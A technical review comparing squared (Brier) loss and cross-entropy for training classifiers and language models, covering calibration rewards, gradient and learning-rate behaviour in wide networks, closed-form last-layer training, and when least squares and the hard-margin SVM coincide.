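A probability cannot exceed 1, so the Brier loss, like squared loss on logistic outputs with targets of 0 and 1, does not penalize overshooting. The Brier loss is also never more than 2, while the cross-entropy of a confident mistake can be arbitrarily large. *this-that-model-1.0* (2026) gives this as a reason for training a small decision-making model on a mixture of the two losses.

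*SGD in Multiclass Logistic Regression* (2026) points out that a model trained with squared loss on its raw outputs does not define class probabilities, so its cross-entropy cannot be computed. Passing the outputs through a softmax gives probabilities but slows learning. In the idealised case that the paper analyses, the rate of progress is multiplied by Kp(1 − p)/(K − 1), where K is the number of classes and p is the probability of the correct one. If all classes start out equally likely, this factor is initially 1/K, so with 50,000 tokens the model would at first learn 50,000 times more slowly than with cross-entropy at the same learning rate.

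### Training language models with the Brier score

Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, trained transformers from scratch to translate and summarise text. These models also learned more slowly with the Brier score than with cross-entropy. They ended up worse on all three datasets, although the settings had been tuned for cross-entropy.

Switching from cross-entropy to the Brier score partway through training worked better. For a translation model trained for the same total number of steps, the switch raised the English–German score on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, from 27.6 to 28.0. The gains were larger for LLaMA-7B, a pretrained language model fine-tuned to follow instructions. Its average BLEU score over four translation directions was 17.6 with cross-entropy and 20.9 with the Brier score. For the larger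 LLaMA-13B, the averages were 20.7 and 22.4.

BLEU measures the quality of whole translations, not the share of tokens predicted correctly, so these gains do not show that fine-tuning on the Brier score lowers the 0-1 error. This fine-tuning also considerably raised the cross-entropy of the English–German model, even though the same probabilities minimise both losses when the model is unrestricted.

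Jiang, Zang and Yu (2026), in *Continued Training of Continuous Language Flows with Token Identity Squared Supervision*, found a similar conflict in a different kind of language model. Their models generate text by gradually removing noise from a sequence of vectors, each of which represents a token. This allows another squared loss, the squared distance between the predicted vector and the true token's vector. But the predicted vector is an average of all the token vectors, weighted by their probabilities, so different sets of probabilities can give the same vector, and therefore the same loss, even when their Brier scores differ.

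Jiang and colleagues started from the same pretrained models, continued training with each loss, and measured perplexity, the exponential of the average cross-entropy per token. Lower perplexity means more predictable text. The table gives their results on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, with the token vectors held fixed. A separate model, GPT-2 large, scored the generated text. The two measures for real text differ in how they handle the trained model's use of its own earlier predictions.

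| Loss in continued training | Generated text | Real text, first measure | Real text, second measure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Squared loss on vectors | 43.7 | 40.4 | 27.3 |
| Cross-entropy | 53.6 | 38.4 | 28.3 |
| Brier score | 34.9 | 41.6 | 27.2 |

The Brier score gave the most predictable generated text, but cross-entropy did better on the first measure for real text. On a second dataset, the One Billion Word Benchmark, the Brier score again gave the most predictable generated text, while cross-entropy had the lowest perplexity on both measures for real text. Jiang and colleagues describe the first measure as an upper bound on the model's true loss and the second only as a separate score, so the first is a better guide to how well a model predicts real text. Predictable generated text can still be poor, since repetitive text is easy to predict.

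The Brier score can also be used purely to measure a model's quality. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses it for models that produce samples of text without giving their probabilities, so their cross-entropy can't be computed. The Brier score can be estimated by drawing two samples, adding one point for each that matches the true token, and subtracting one point if they match each other. On average, this gives 2p_y − (p₁² + … + p_C²), which is 1 minus the Brier loss.

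Their full measure, BrierLM, combines such scores for sequences of one to four tokens. They compared it with cross-entropy at many points during the training of conventional language models, for which cross-entropy is available. The correlation was −0.966, so a model with lower cross-entropy nearly always had a higher BrierLM. This supports using BrierLM to compare models trained in the usual way. It may be less reliable for models trained on the Brier score itself, because fine-tuning on that score improved one measure and worsened the other in the 2024 translation experiment.

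### Rewards for correct and confident answers

Developers often train language models to reason by reinforcement learning, in which the model generates an answer and receives a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is not. This rewards a lucky guess as much as a well-founded answer. Damani and colleagues therefore asked the model to state its confidence q as well, and subtracted a squared penalty from the reward:

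reward = a − (q − a)², where a is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

If an answer has probability p of being correct, the best confidence to state is q = p. The expected penalty is then p(1 − p), and the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct.

Cross-entropy does not work as a penalty here. With q = p, the expected reward would be p + p log p + (1 − p) log(1 − p), which is negative for any p between 0 and about 0.65. If a model's best answer had a 50% chance of being correct, giving it would earn an expected reward of −0.19. The model could get 0 instead by giving an answer that was certain to be wrong and stating a confidence of zero. The squared penalty avoids this because it is bounded.

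Damani and colleagues tested the reward on questions that require combining facts from several passages. Accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 63.0% when the reward depended only on correctness, and the average calibration gap fell from 0.37 to 0.03. On six other datasets, the gap fell from 0.46 to 0.21. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the same combination of correctness and squared penalty, along with the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning.

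Fan (2026), in *Beyond Sharpening*, applies the Brier score to the answers themselves and shows exactly how it differs from accuracy. Let q(a) be the probability that the model gives answer a, and let a∗ be the correct answer. The probability that a single sampled answer is correct is

q(a∗) = ½[2q(a∗) − Σq(a)²] + ½Σq(a)²,

where the sums run over all possible answers. The bracket is the Brier score in its higher-is-better form. The last term is half the probability that two sampled answers agree, whether or not they are right, so rewarding accuracy alone also rewards the model for repeating itself.

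Suppose a model cannot distinguish two kinds of problem, and the correct answer is A for 70% of them and B for the rest. Maximising accuracy leads it to answer A every time, which is right 70% of the time. Maximising the Brier score leads it to answer A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, so a single answer is right only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of the time. Its most frequent answer is still A, so a majority vote over many samples is right 70% of the time. On a problem where B is correct, 16 attempts include B with probability 99.7%, whereas the model trained for accuracy never produces it.

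Fan looked for this effect by training a language model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems, using a standard reward for correct answers. Single-answer accuracy rose from 51.5% to 55.7%. Majority-vote accuracy over 16 answers fell from 68.0% to 66.8%, and the share of problems with at least one correct answer among the 16 stayed at 83.6%. Fan's proposed alternative, which trains mostly on the Brier score and restores the other term near the end, has so far been tested only in simulations. In one simulation, training with the Brier score raised the share of problems solved within 16 attempts from 86.6% to 97.8%.

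## How the choice of loss changes the training of a network

A network designed for cross-entropy usually needs several changes before it trains well with squared loss. Hui and Belkin removed the softmax, adjusted the learning rate (usually upwards) and, for most tasks with many classes, rescaled the loss. All three changes affect how far each training step moves the weights.

### Gradients with and without the softmax

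Suppose a two-class network converts its output f into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−f)) for the true class. The derivative of cross-entropy with respect to f is p − 1. If training minimises (1 − p)² instead, the derivative is −2p(1 − p)², because the chain rule multiplies by the slope of the logistic function, p(1 − p). Squared loss on the raw output, (1 − f)², has derivative −2(1 − f).

| Probability p | Raw output f | Cross-entropy | Squared loss on p | Squared loss on f |
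| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.0001 | −9.21 | −1.00 | −0.0002 | −20.4 |
| 0.01 | −4.60 | −0.99 | −0.02 | −11.2 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.50 | −0.25 | −2 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | −0.01 | −0.0002 | +7.2 |

A negative derivative means that gradient descent raises the output. At p = 0.01 the network is confidently wrong, and the derivative of cross-entropy is close to its maximum size. The derivative of squared loss on the probability is about fifty times smaller, and it shrinks further as the mistake gets worse. A network trained with squared loss that starts out badly wrong on some examples can therefore take a very long time to correct them.

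The same thing happens when a softmax over many classes saturates. Squared loss on the raw output has no such flat region, which is why Hui and Belkin removed the softmax.

But in the last row of the table, the raw gradient of squared loss has the wrong sign for accuracy and pulls a correct output back down. Palenicek, Vogt and colleagues (2025) prove in *XQC* that the gradient of squared loss with respect to the outputs can be arbitrarily large, while that of softmax cross-entropy never has a length above √2. In their experiments, cross-entropy also gave lower condition numbers than squared loss. The condition number is the ratio of the largest curvature of the loss to the smallest. Gradient descent is slow when this ratio is high, because a step small enough for the steepest direction makes little progress in the flattest.

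Those experiments concern reinforcement learning, where the network predicts future reward. The cross-entropy version predicted a distribution over 101 possible values and the squared-loss version predicted a single number, so the two versions differed in more than their loss. The results are only indirect evidence about classifiers.

### A thousand outputs with 999 zeros

With 1,000 classes, a one-hot label contains 999 zeros. A network that outputs zero for every class has an average squared error of 0.001 per output, although it cannot classify anything. To lower this error, training has to raise the correct output without moving the other 999 too far from zero.

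Suppose the network outputs 0.5 for the true class and values 0.03 away from zero for each of the other 999 classes. It classifies the example correctly, but its squared loss is 0.25 + 999 × 0.0009 = 1.15, higher than the loss of 1 it would get by outputting all zeros. Cross-entropy is lower for the correct prediction, at about 6.4, than for all zeros, at about 6.9.

Hui and Belkin's rescaled loss gives the true class more weight. With C classes and true class y, it is

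(1/C) × [k(f_y − M)² + (sum of f_j² over all j ≠ y)].

Here k is the weight of the true class, and M replaces 1 as that class's target. Hui and Belkin used k = 15 and M = 30 for the two datasets with 1,000 classes, ImageNet and Librispeech, and k = 1 and M = 15 for speech tasks with 42 and 52 classes. For all other tasks they set both parameters to 1, which gives ordinary squared loss. Those tasks include enwik8, which has 204 classes and is one of the few where cross-entropy clearly did better, so rescaling might have narrowed the gap there.

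Multiplying the outputs in the example by 30 shows the effect of k. The true class then gets 15, and each of the others misses zero by 0.9. Without the factor 1/C, the rescaled loss is 15 × 15² + 999 × 0.81, or about 4,200. Predicting all zeros now gives a loss of 15 × 30² = 13,500, so the correct prediction has a much lower loss.

M alone does not change how the loss ranks predictions. With k = 1, making the target and every output M times larger makes the loss M² times larger, so the ranking of any two predictions stays the same. But M does change the course of training. When all outputs are near zero, the derivative of the loss with respect to the true-class output is −2kM/C. For 1,000 classes this is −0.002 without rescaling and −0.9 with the chosen values of k and M, which is close to the −0.999 that cross-entropy gives. This may be much of the reason that rescaling speeds up training.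 Hui and Belkin suspect that networks designed and tuned for squared loss would not need it.

With unlimited data and a free choice of function, the most probable class still has the largest output after rescaling. The best output for a class with probability p is kMp/(1 + (k − 1)p), which rises with p. But the outputs are no longer proportional to the probabilities. With k = 15 and M = 30, a class with probability 0.1 gets an output of 18.75 and a class with probability 0.5 gets 28.1.

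### The argument for weighting the true class

The weight k comes from Demirkaya, Chen and Oymak (2020), *Exploring the Role of Loss Functions in Multiclass Classification*. They count the conditions that training must satisfy. With n examples and K classes, squared loss sets a target for every output on every example, giving K × n equations. Cross-entropy mostly requires the true class to score higher than the others, which they treat as about n conditions. The same network is therefore less overparameterised under squared loss, and they argue that this makes it harder to train. A larger k gives more weight to the equations for the true class and less to the rest.

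A linear classifier illustrates how the two losses can differ. Suppose every input in a class sits at the same point, its class centre, and the K centres span only r dimensions. If K is larger than r, no linear map can reproduce all K one-hot labels, and at least a fraction 1 − r/K of the initial squared loss remains. With 1,000 classes and 512 features, that is about 49%. Cross-entropy can still approach zero if the centres have length 1 and point in clearly different directions, because scaling up the weights widens the gap between the correct class's score and the others.

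But the remaining squared loss need not cause any mistakes. If the 1,000 centres are spread evenly over the 512 dimensions, the least-squares output is about 0.51 for the true class and typically within about 0.02 of zero for the others. The classifier is therefore right every time, even though almost half of the loss remains. The theorem shows that squared loss is harder to reduce, but the evidence for lower accuracy comes from the experiments.

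Demirkaya and colleagues trained a wide residual network with 36.5 million parameters on CIFAR-100, tuning the initial learning rate by hand for each loss. For the weighted squared loss, they set k to the square root of K − 1, where K is the number of classes, so k was about 5 for 25 classes and 10 for 100. On 25 randomly chosen classes, cross-entropy, plain squared loss and weighted squared loss all fitted the training data almost perfectly. Cross-entropy had the highest test accuracy, followed by weighted squared loss and then plain squared loss.

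On all 100 classes, plain squared loss stalled below 20% test accuracy, despite an aggressive search for better learning rates. The weighted version reached about 65%, much closer to cross-entropy. The weight can also be too large. If the loss counted only the true class, a network could reach zero loss by outputting the target value for every class on every input. With a very large weight, accuracy fell to chance.

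The collapse at 100 classes is not inevitable. Hu, Wang and colleagues later reached about 79% accuracy on CIFAR-100 with squared loss, close to their result with cross-entropy. The earlier collapse was plausibly a failure of optimisation in one setup, since the network had seven times as many parameters as equations and still could not fit them.

Demirkaya and colleagues also trained a network with squared loss on 25 random classes and on 25 kinds of mammal. The network eventually fitted both sets perfectly, but it learned the mammals more slowly and classified new mammal examples less accurately. This fits their theory, in which similar class centres raise the squared loss. However, similar classes are harder to tell apart under any loss, and without a cross-entropy run, the comparison can't show how much of the drop in accuracy was due to squared loss.

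### Learning times with many classes

In an appendix, *SGD in Multiclass Logistic Regression* (2026) calculates how long a linear model takes to learn each class under three losses. Each class has a single input of length 1, and the inputs are at right angles to each other. The weights start at zero, and the steps are so small that training is effectively continuous. The table gives the time until the true class reaches an output of 1/2 for squared loss on raw outputs, or a probability of 1/2 for the other two losses. Here π is the share of examples in the class.

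| Loss | Order of the learning time | With K = 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Squared loss on raw outputs | 1/π | 0.35/π |
| Cross-entropy | (log K)/π | 7.9/π |
| Squared loss after softmax | K/π | 510/π |

The figures for 1,000 classes follow from the appendix's exact solutions, with squared loss as a plain sum of squares in both rows.

The choice of loss affects how quickly the network learns at the start of training, especially when the number of classes, K, is large. With a softmax, the true class starts with a probability of only 1/K. Under cross-entropy, this probability at first grows at a rate proportional to itself, so it reaches 1/2 in a time of order log K. Under squared loss after the softmax, the rate is proportional to the square of the probability, and reaching 1/2 takes a time of order K. If squared loss is applied to the raw outputs instead, the true class's output starts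 at zero and closes a fixed fraction of the gap to 1 per unit of time, however many classes there are.

Squared loss on raw outputs also does best late in training, when it falls exponentially. Under cross-entropy, the loss falls only as K/t, where t is the training time. If training instead minimises squared loss after the softmax, the model's cross-entropy falls even more slowly, as 1/√t.

Hui and Belkin found that with 1,000 classes, squared loss took longer to converge than cross-entropy on both Librispeech and ImageNet, even with rescaling. With two classes, the training curves were similar for both losses. The idealised model instead predicts that squared loss should be the fastest choice for many classes, but it leaves out two likely reasons for the slower convergence. Its inputs are at right angles, so raising the output for one class never changes the output for another, whereas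 the features of real images overlap. It also assumes continuous training, whereas real training takes discrete steps that can be too large.

The learning times measure how long the model takes to become confident, not how long it takes to reach a given accuracy. In this model, the true class has the largest output as soon as training begins under all three losses, but the time to become confident differs. That difference matters more when the data are noisy, since noise can easily reverse a very small lead.

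### Large learning rates in wide networks

The largest step size at which training still works depends on the loss. *On the Surprising Effectiveness of Large Learning Rates under Standard Width Scaling* (Haas, Bordt and colleagues, 2025) offers this as a possible explanation for the practical success of cross-entropy. The paper studies how training changes as a network gets wider, with more units in each hidden layer. In the standard setup, each layer's initial weights are random, with variance inversely proportional to the layer's number of inputs, and all layers share one learning rate.

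The output of the last layer is a weighted sum over n hidden units. If the squared activity of those units averages 1, one gradient step on an example changes the output for that example by −ηng, where η is the learning rate and g is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output. Each weight changes only slightly, but all n changes push the output in the same direction, so the total change grows with the width n.

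With n = 1,024 and η = 0.01, training only the last layer on a single example with a target of 1 changes the output by 10.24 times the derivative at each step. Under squared loss, an output that starts at 0 becomes 20, −378 and 7,393 after the first three steps. Each step overshoots the target by more than the previous error, so the next step is larger. Training is stable only if η is below 1/n, or about 0.001.

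With logistic cross-entropy, the same learning rate gives outputs of 5.12, 5.18 and 5.24. The first step is large, but it raises the probability of the correct class to 0.994, so the gradient almost disappears. Even if the next example had the same features and the opposite label, the output would only move to about −5.1, because the derivative of the loss with respect to the output never exceeds 1 in size.

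For networks with at least two hidden layers, trained by stochastic gradient descent, Haas and colleagues prove that the learning rate has the following effects as n grows:

| Learning rate | Cross-entropy | Squared loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1/n or smaller | Stable | Stable |
| Larger than 1/n, up to 1/√n | Outputs grow with width, but training stays stable | Training diverges |
| Larger than 1/√n | Training diverges | Training diverges |

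In the middle case, called "controlled divergence", the outputs grow without bound as the network gets wider, but cross-entropy depends on them only through the softmax, whose values stay between 0 and 1. The gradients and the activity of the hidden layers therefore remain under control. Above 1/√n, the hidden layers become unstable even with cross-entropy.

In the standard setup, only cross-entropy allows a learning rate of 1/√n, where n is the network's width. This matters because a rate of 1/n is too small for a wide network to learn well. At that smaller rate, the changes in the hidden layers shrink as 1/√n, so a very wide network hardly adapts its features to the data and behaves like a kernel method with a fixed kernel. At a learning rate of 1/√n, all hidden layers after the first change by the same amount at every width.

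Experiments on networks up to 16,384 units wide agreed well with these limits. In deep fully connected networks of width n, the largest stable learning rate fell roughly as 1/n with squared loss and as 1/√n with cross-entropy, and the best learning rate was often close to the largest stable one. Widening such a network from 256 to 4,096 units therefore means cutting the learning rate by a factor of about 16 with squared loss but only about 4 with cross-entropy.

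Haas and colleagues also tested two other explanations for why large learning rates work. The first is that training diverges and then recovers, as it can in networks of limited width. But in a simple linear network with squared loss, the largest stable learning rate still fell as 1/n. The second is that the weight changes stop lining up with the hidden activity during training, so their effects no longer add up. But in transformers, the measured alignment hardly depended on width, even after about 2,000 batches.

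Putting a softmax before squared loss keeps the predictions bounded, but the gradient vanishes once the raw outputs are large, as in the first table, and the network stops learning. Normalising the raw outputs before squared loss worked better. In eight-layer networks on CIFAR-10, it stabilised training much as cross-entropy does and made learning rates of order 1/√n usable.

### When the advantage of cross-entropy disappears

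A more general remedy is the Maximal Update Parameterisation, or μP, introduced by Yang and Hu in 2021. It starts the output weights at a size of about 1/n instead of 1/√n, where n is the network's width, and scales the learning rate separately for each type of layer. Every layer then learns at the same pace at any width, and the outputs stay bounded under both losses. If squared loss does worse because training is unstable, cross-entropy should have a clear advantage in the standard setup and little or none under μP.

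To test this prediction, Haas and colleagues trained eight-layer fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They used plain stochastic gradient descent without momentum, weight decay or a learning-rate schedule, and picked the best learning rate for each loss at each width. In the standard setup, cross-entropy did much better than squared loss. Under μP the gap was much smaller, and squared loss was slightly ahead.

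The gap was also much smaller in the standard setup with Adam, an optimiser that divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. A huge gradient no longer causes a huge step, so Adam provides some of the protection that otherwise comes from cross-entropy. Transformers such as BERT are usually trained with Adam or one of its variants, which may help explain why squared loss did well with BERT in Hui and Belkin's experiments.

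These results support the proposed mechanism, because changing the initialisation and learning rates removed the deficit without changing the loss function. However, the experiments measured training accuracy after a single pass through the data, which shows how quickly the networks learn but not how accurate they become on new examples after full training. Both datasets have only ten classes, so the experiments do not show whether μP would help with the difficulties of having many outputs.

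Haas and colleagues suggest that the growth of the outputs may partly explain why networks trained with cross-entropy are overconfident, and that wide networks might be better calibrated under μP. They did not test this, but it fits the finding of Hu, Wang and colleagues that squared loss gave better-calibrated image classifiers.

### Solving for the last layer exactly

With squared loss, unlike cross-entropy, there is an explicit formula for the best weights of a linear last layer when the earlier layers are fixed, because finding those weights is a least-squares problem. *Closed-Form Last Layer Optimization* (Galashov, Da Costa and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula throughout training, alternating between solving for the last layer and taking an ordinary gradient step on the rest of the network.

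Solving for the last-layer weights on one small batch would fit that batch too closely, so the method adds a penalty on their distance from the previous weights. The gradient step can ignore how the solution depends on the earlier layers. That part of the gradient is zero because, at the optimum, a small change in the last-layer weights does not change the loss to first order.

On CIFAR-100, with one-hot labels as targets, the method beat cross-entropy with two kinds of network:

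| Network | Closed-form squared loss | Cross-entropy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18 | 68.6% | 66.2% |
| Vision transformer, batches of 128 | 47.4% | 45.0% |
| Vision transformer, batches of 1,024 | 50.4% | 46.2% |

Most of this gain seems to come from keeping the last layer close to its optimum, which is easier with squared loss, rather than from the loss itself. When Galashov and colleagues trained ResNet-18 with cross-entropy and ran five steps of an iterative solver on the last layer after each update of the other layers, accuracy rose from 66.2% to 67.9%, which is 1.7 points of the 2.4-point gain. All these accuracies are well below the 79% or so that Hu, Wang and colleagues reached with either loss, so the results may not carry over to stronger training setups.

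The method also trained stably at a learning rate of 0.1, the largest for which Galashov and colleagues report a direct comparison, while ordinary squared loss with stochastic gradient descent was unstable at that rate. The analysis of wide networks would suggest this result, because the instability under squared loss starts with oversized steps in the last layer, and solving that layer exactly cannot overshoot the minimum.

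The order was different on ImageNet, where the closed-form method did better than ordinary squared loss but worse than cross-entropy. Galashov and colleagues ran each method only once in this comparison, using an NF-Net-F0 network.

### Is the deficit due to the loss or the recipe?

Galashov and colleagues offer two explanations for the ImageNet result. Cross-entropy may have properties that suit classification, or researchers may have spent years refining the training recipes used with it. They also note that ImageNet has ten times as many classes as CIFAR-100.

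Several details of the experiment support the second explanation. The learning-rate schedule, data augmentation and label smoothing all came from a published recipe for NF-Nets. Galashov and colleagues did search over the peak learning rate, and ordinary squared loss worked best at 1.0 instead of the recipe's 1.6, so at least one of the recipe's settings did not suit it. They also left out the parameters k and M, because including them makes the closed-form solution require much more computation when there are many classes.

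Label smoothing helps with cross-entropy but not with squared loss. It takes a small share ε of each label from the true class and spreads it equally over all C classes. With cross-entropy, this gives the outputs a finite target, so pushing them ever further apart no longer lowers the loss. Squared loss already has finite targets. If the last layer is linear with a bias term and there is no penalty on the weights, smoothing only changes the best outputs from f to (1 − ε)f + ε/C, so the same class still has the largest output.

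The strongest evidence that the training recipe matters comes from Kornblith and colleagues, who tuned each loss separately on ImageNet and found that rescaled squared loss matched plain cross-entropy. Squared loss can therefore work well even with a thousand classes. It is less clear whether tuning would also close the gap for EfficientNet, where squared loss trailed even with rescaling, or for NF-Net-F0.

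The recipe does not explain everything, though, because the loss creates the need for a special recipe. Squared loss has an unbounded gradient, which limits the learning rate in the standard setup, and it sets a target for every output, which causes trouble when there are many outputs. Cross-entropy avoids both problems without any extra parameters. For someone able to tune k, M and the learning rate, this advantage may make little difference to final accuracy, but it makes cross-entropy the safer default for a new architecture.

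A more direct test would be to train large networks on 1,000 classes under μP, with both losses fully tuned. Haas and colleagues compared the losses under μP, but on only ten classes. The ImageNet comparisons by Hui and Belkin, Kornblith and colleagues, and Galashov and colleagues did not use μP.

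## When squared loss and cross-entropy yield the same linear classifier

Tuning can bring the accuracy of squared loss close to that of cross-entropy, but it does not explain why the two losses should lead to similar classifiers. For linear models, Muthukumar and colleagues proved that when Gaussian features greatly outnumber the training examples, gradient descent very probably leads to the same classifier under both losses.

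The training set has n examples x₁, …, xₙ with d features each, and labels yᵢ of +1 or −1. The classifier predicts the sign of w·x, without an intercept. When d is larger than n and the examples are linearly independent, many weight vectors w have zero squared loss, so the one that training reaches depends on the algorithm. An algorithm's tendency to reach a particular solution is called its implicit bias.

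### Where gradient descent ends up

Under squared loss, each gradient step adds a multiple of every example to the weight vector w. If w starts at zero, it therefore remains a weighted sum of the examples. With small enough steps, the loss falls to zero, so the final w also reproduces every label.

Any other weight vector that reproduces the labels has the form w + u, where u is perpendicular to every example. Since w is a weighted sum of examples, u is also perpendicular to w, and ‖w + u‖² = ‖w‖² + ‖u‖². Gradient descent has therefore found the minimum-norm interpolator, the smallest weight vector that fits every label. Starting from nonzero weights can give a different solution, because training never changes the part of the starting weights perpendicular to all the examples.

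Under cross-entropy, the weights grow forever on separable data, but the predictions depend only on their direction. Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that this direction approaches that of the hard-margin SVM, the smallest weight vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1. This happens because an example with a large margin m contributes to the gradient roughly in proportion to e^(−m), so an example with margin 10 has about 2.7 times the influence of one with margin 11. If the weights double, the margins become 20 and 22, and the ratio rises to about 7.4. As the weights keep growing, nearly all of each step eventually comes from the examples with the smallest margins.

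Gradient descent leads to this solution, and so does adding a squared penalty on the weights to the cross-entropy and letting the penalty shrink to zero, as *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification* (2025) describes.

The SVM is the smallest weight vector that gives every training example a margin of at least 1, while the minimum-norm interpolator is the smallest that makes every margin exactly 1. The SVM is determined by its support vectors, which all have a margin of exactly 1. So if every training example is a support vector, the SVM also interpolates the labels. No interpolator can be smaller, since every interpolator meets the SVM's constraints. The SVM is therefore the minimum-norm interpolator, and the two losses lead to the same classifier.

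### A test for any dataset

Whether the two solutions coincide can be checked without training either model. Let K be the n × n matrix of inner products between examples, with entries xᵢ·xⱼ, and let y be the vector of labels. The interpolator is a weighted sum of examples, w = β₁x₁ + … + βₙxₙ, and its outputs on the training set are Kβ. These have to equal y, so β = K⁻¹y. The two solutions coincide if

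yᵢ(K⁻¹y)ᵢ ≥ 0 for every i.

In other words, the interpolator must never give a positive example a negative weight, or a negative example a positive one.

To see why this is enough, let v be any weight vector that gives every example a margin of at least 1. Then

w·v = Σ βᵢ(xᵢ·v) = Σ (yᵢβᵢ) × yᵢ(xᵢ·v) ≥ Σ yᵢβᵢ = ‖w‖².

The inequality holds because each yᵢβᵢ is at least zero and each margin yᵢ(xᵢ·v) is at least 1. The last step uses yᵢ = xᵢ·w. Since w·v is at most ‖w‖‖v‖, v cannot be shorter than w, so w is the hard-margin SVM solution.

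The condition is also necessary. If yᵢβᵢ is negative for some example, raising that example's target margin from 1 to 1 + t changes the squared length of the smallest weight vector that meets the targets by 2t·yᵢβᵢ plus a term proportional to t². This change is negative for small t, so the SVM can find a shorter weight vector than the interpolator's by giving the example a margin above 1.

Muthukumar and colleagues proved that the condition, with > in place of ≥, makes every example a support vector. Hsu, Muthukumar and Xu (2022), in *On the proliferation of support vectors in high dimensions*, proved the converse and found an equivalent condition that is easier to interpret. Every example is a support vector exactly when, for every i, the minimum-norm interpolator fitted to the other examples gives example i a margin below 1. This condition fails if, for some example, the interpolator fitted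 to the others already outputs that example's label or a value beyond it.

### Two points that fail

Suppose x₁ = (1, 0) and x₂ = (2, 1), both with label +1. Then K has rows (1, 2) and (2, 5), and K⁻¹y = (3, −1). The second entry is negative, so the minimum-norm interpolator and the hard-margin SVM differ. The interpolator is 3x₁ − x₂ = (1, −1), with length 1.41, while the SVM solution is (1, 0), with length 1.

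Both classify the two training points correctly, and the interpolator has zero squared loss. The SVM gives x₂ a margin of 2, but zero squared loss requires a margin of exactly 1, so the interpolator gives the second feature a negative weight. At the new point (1, 2), the interpolator outputs −1 and the SVM outputs +1. The angle between the weight vectors is 45 degrees, so the two classifiers disagree on a quarter of all input directions.

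The leave-one-out condition gives the same result. The interpolator for x₁ alone is (1, 0), and its output at x₂ is 2, which is above 1.

Having enough features to fit the labels exactly therefore does not guarantee that the two losses agree. When the model is less flexible, least squares can misclassify training points even if the data are separable. An exact fit prevents those mistakes, but the two losses can still lead to different predictions on new inputs.

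### Why nearly orthogonal examples pass

If the examples are all at right angles to each other, K is diagonal, and its diagonal entries are the examples' squared lengths. Then yᵢ(K⁻¹y)ᵢ = 1/‖xᵢ‖², which is positive, so every example is a support vector. Fitting one label has no effect on the output for any other example, so the leave-one-out margins are all zero.

Random examples with many features are nearly orthogonal. If the d features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the squared length of an example is about d, while the inner product of two examples is typically about √d in size. With 10,000 features, the squared length is about 10,000 and the inner product is typically about 100 in size. But each example interacts with all the others, and their combined effect could still be large, so the number of features has to grow with the number of examples to keep that effect small.

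A rough calculation shows how fast. Take Gaussian features and labels that do not depend on them. When d is much larger than n, the interpolator fitted to the other examples has a squared length of about n/d, so its output at the omitted example is roughly Gaussian with standard deviation √(n/d). The largest of n such outputs is typically about √(2 log n) standard deviations above zero. It stays below 1 if

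d > 2n log n.

### How many features are enough

Muthukumar and colleagues' theorem has a larger constant but holds for any particular n. For independent Gaussian features with equal variances, and labels fixed in advance, every training example is a support vector with probability at least 1 − 2/n if

d > 10n log n + n − 1.

For 100 examples, this means more than about 4,704 features, and the probability is then at least 98%.

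In real data, the labels depend on the features. A separate part of the theorem covers this case by guaranteeing that the two solutions coincide for every possible labelling at once, but its condition is much stricter. With equal variances and 100 examples, this condition requires about 240 million features. Hsu and colleagues reduced the requirement to the order of n log n features, as long as each label depends only on its own example. Their result also covers independent features that are not Gaussian but have similarly light tails.

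The rough calculation gives the right constant. Ardeshir, Sanford and Hsu (2021), in *Support vector machines and linear regression coincide with very high-dimensional features*, proved that the transition for Gaussian features with equal variances occurs at d = 2n log n, or about 921 features for 100 examples. As n grows, the probability that the two solutions coincide tends to 0 for any fixed constant below 2 and to 1 for any fixed constant above 2. They also simulated features from six distributions, some of them discrete or heavier-tailed, with 400 random datasets for each combination of n and d, and the transition was visibly in the same place for all six.

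If d is only proportional to n, the solutions are therefore very unlikely to coincide exactly on large datasets, but they may still be close. Hsu and colleagues quote a formula by Buhot and Gordon for the typical share of examples that are support vectors in this case. With ten times as many features as examples, the formula gives 99.8%, so about two in 1,000 examples would not be support vectors. Exact agreement on 1,000 examples would require about 13,800 features instead of 10,000.

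Lai and Muthukumar (2023) proved a version of this approximate agreement in *General Loss Functions Lead to (Approximate) Interpolation in High Dimensions*. When the features have equal variances and both solutions are scaled to length 1, the distance between them is at most a constant times √(n/d). The solutions therefore become close once d is much larger than n, and the extra factor of log n is not needed.

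Their result applies to a wider family of losses, including some that fall only polynomially as the margin grows. But with a polynomial loss, the classifier matches the interpolator exactly only if y is an eigenvector of K, which is much less likely than the condition for cross-entropy. Orthogonal examples of different lengths satisfy the cross-entropy condition but generally not the polynomial one. So only the exact match, not the approximate one, depends on cross-entropy's exponential tail.

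This equivalence also depends on measuring the size of the weights by their Euclidean length, as gradient descent implicitly does. Ardeshir and colleagues studied the corresponding problem with size measured by the sum of the absolute weights, which favours solutions with many zeros. They conjecture that the SVM and the interpolator then coincide only with far more features than under Euclidean length, and their experiments do not rule out a number that grows exponentially with n.

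### Effective overparameterisation

Examples with many features can still be far from orthogonal if some features vary much more than others. Suppose there are 10,000 independent features, one with variance 10,000 and the rest with variance 1. The first feature contributes about half of each example's squared length, so two examples are usually far from orthogonal despite the other 9,999 features.

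The eigenvalues λ₁, …, λ_d of the features' covariance matrix measure this. Each is the variance of the data along one of d perpendicular directions, and when the features are uncorrelated, the eigenvalues are simply their variances. Hsu and colleagues define two effective dimensions:

d₂ = (Σλⱼ)²/Σλⱼ² and d_∞ = Σλⱼ/(largest λⱼ).

The first effective dimension, d₂, measures how close to orthogonal the examples are. For independent features with mean zero, the squared inner product of two examples averages Σλⱼ², and the squared length of each example averages Σλⱼ. The squared cosine of the angle between them is therefore typically about 1/d₂. The second, d_∞, is small whenever a single direction accounts for much of the variance. If all the variances are equal, both effective dimensions are d. In the example with one dominant feature, d₂ is about 4 and d_∞ is about 2.

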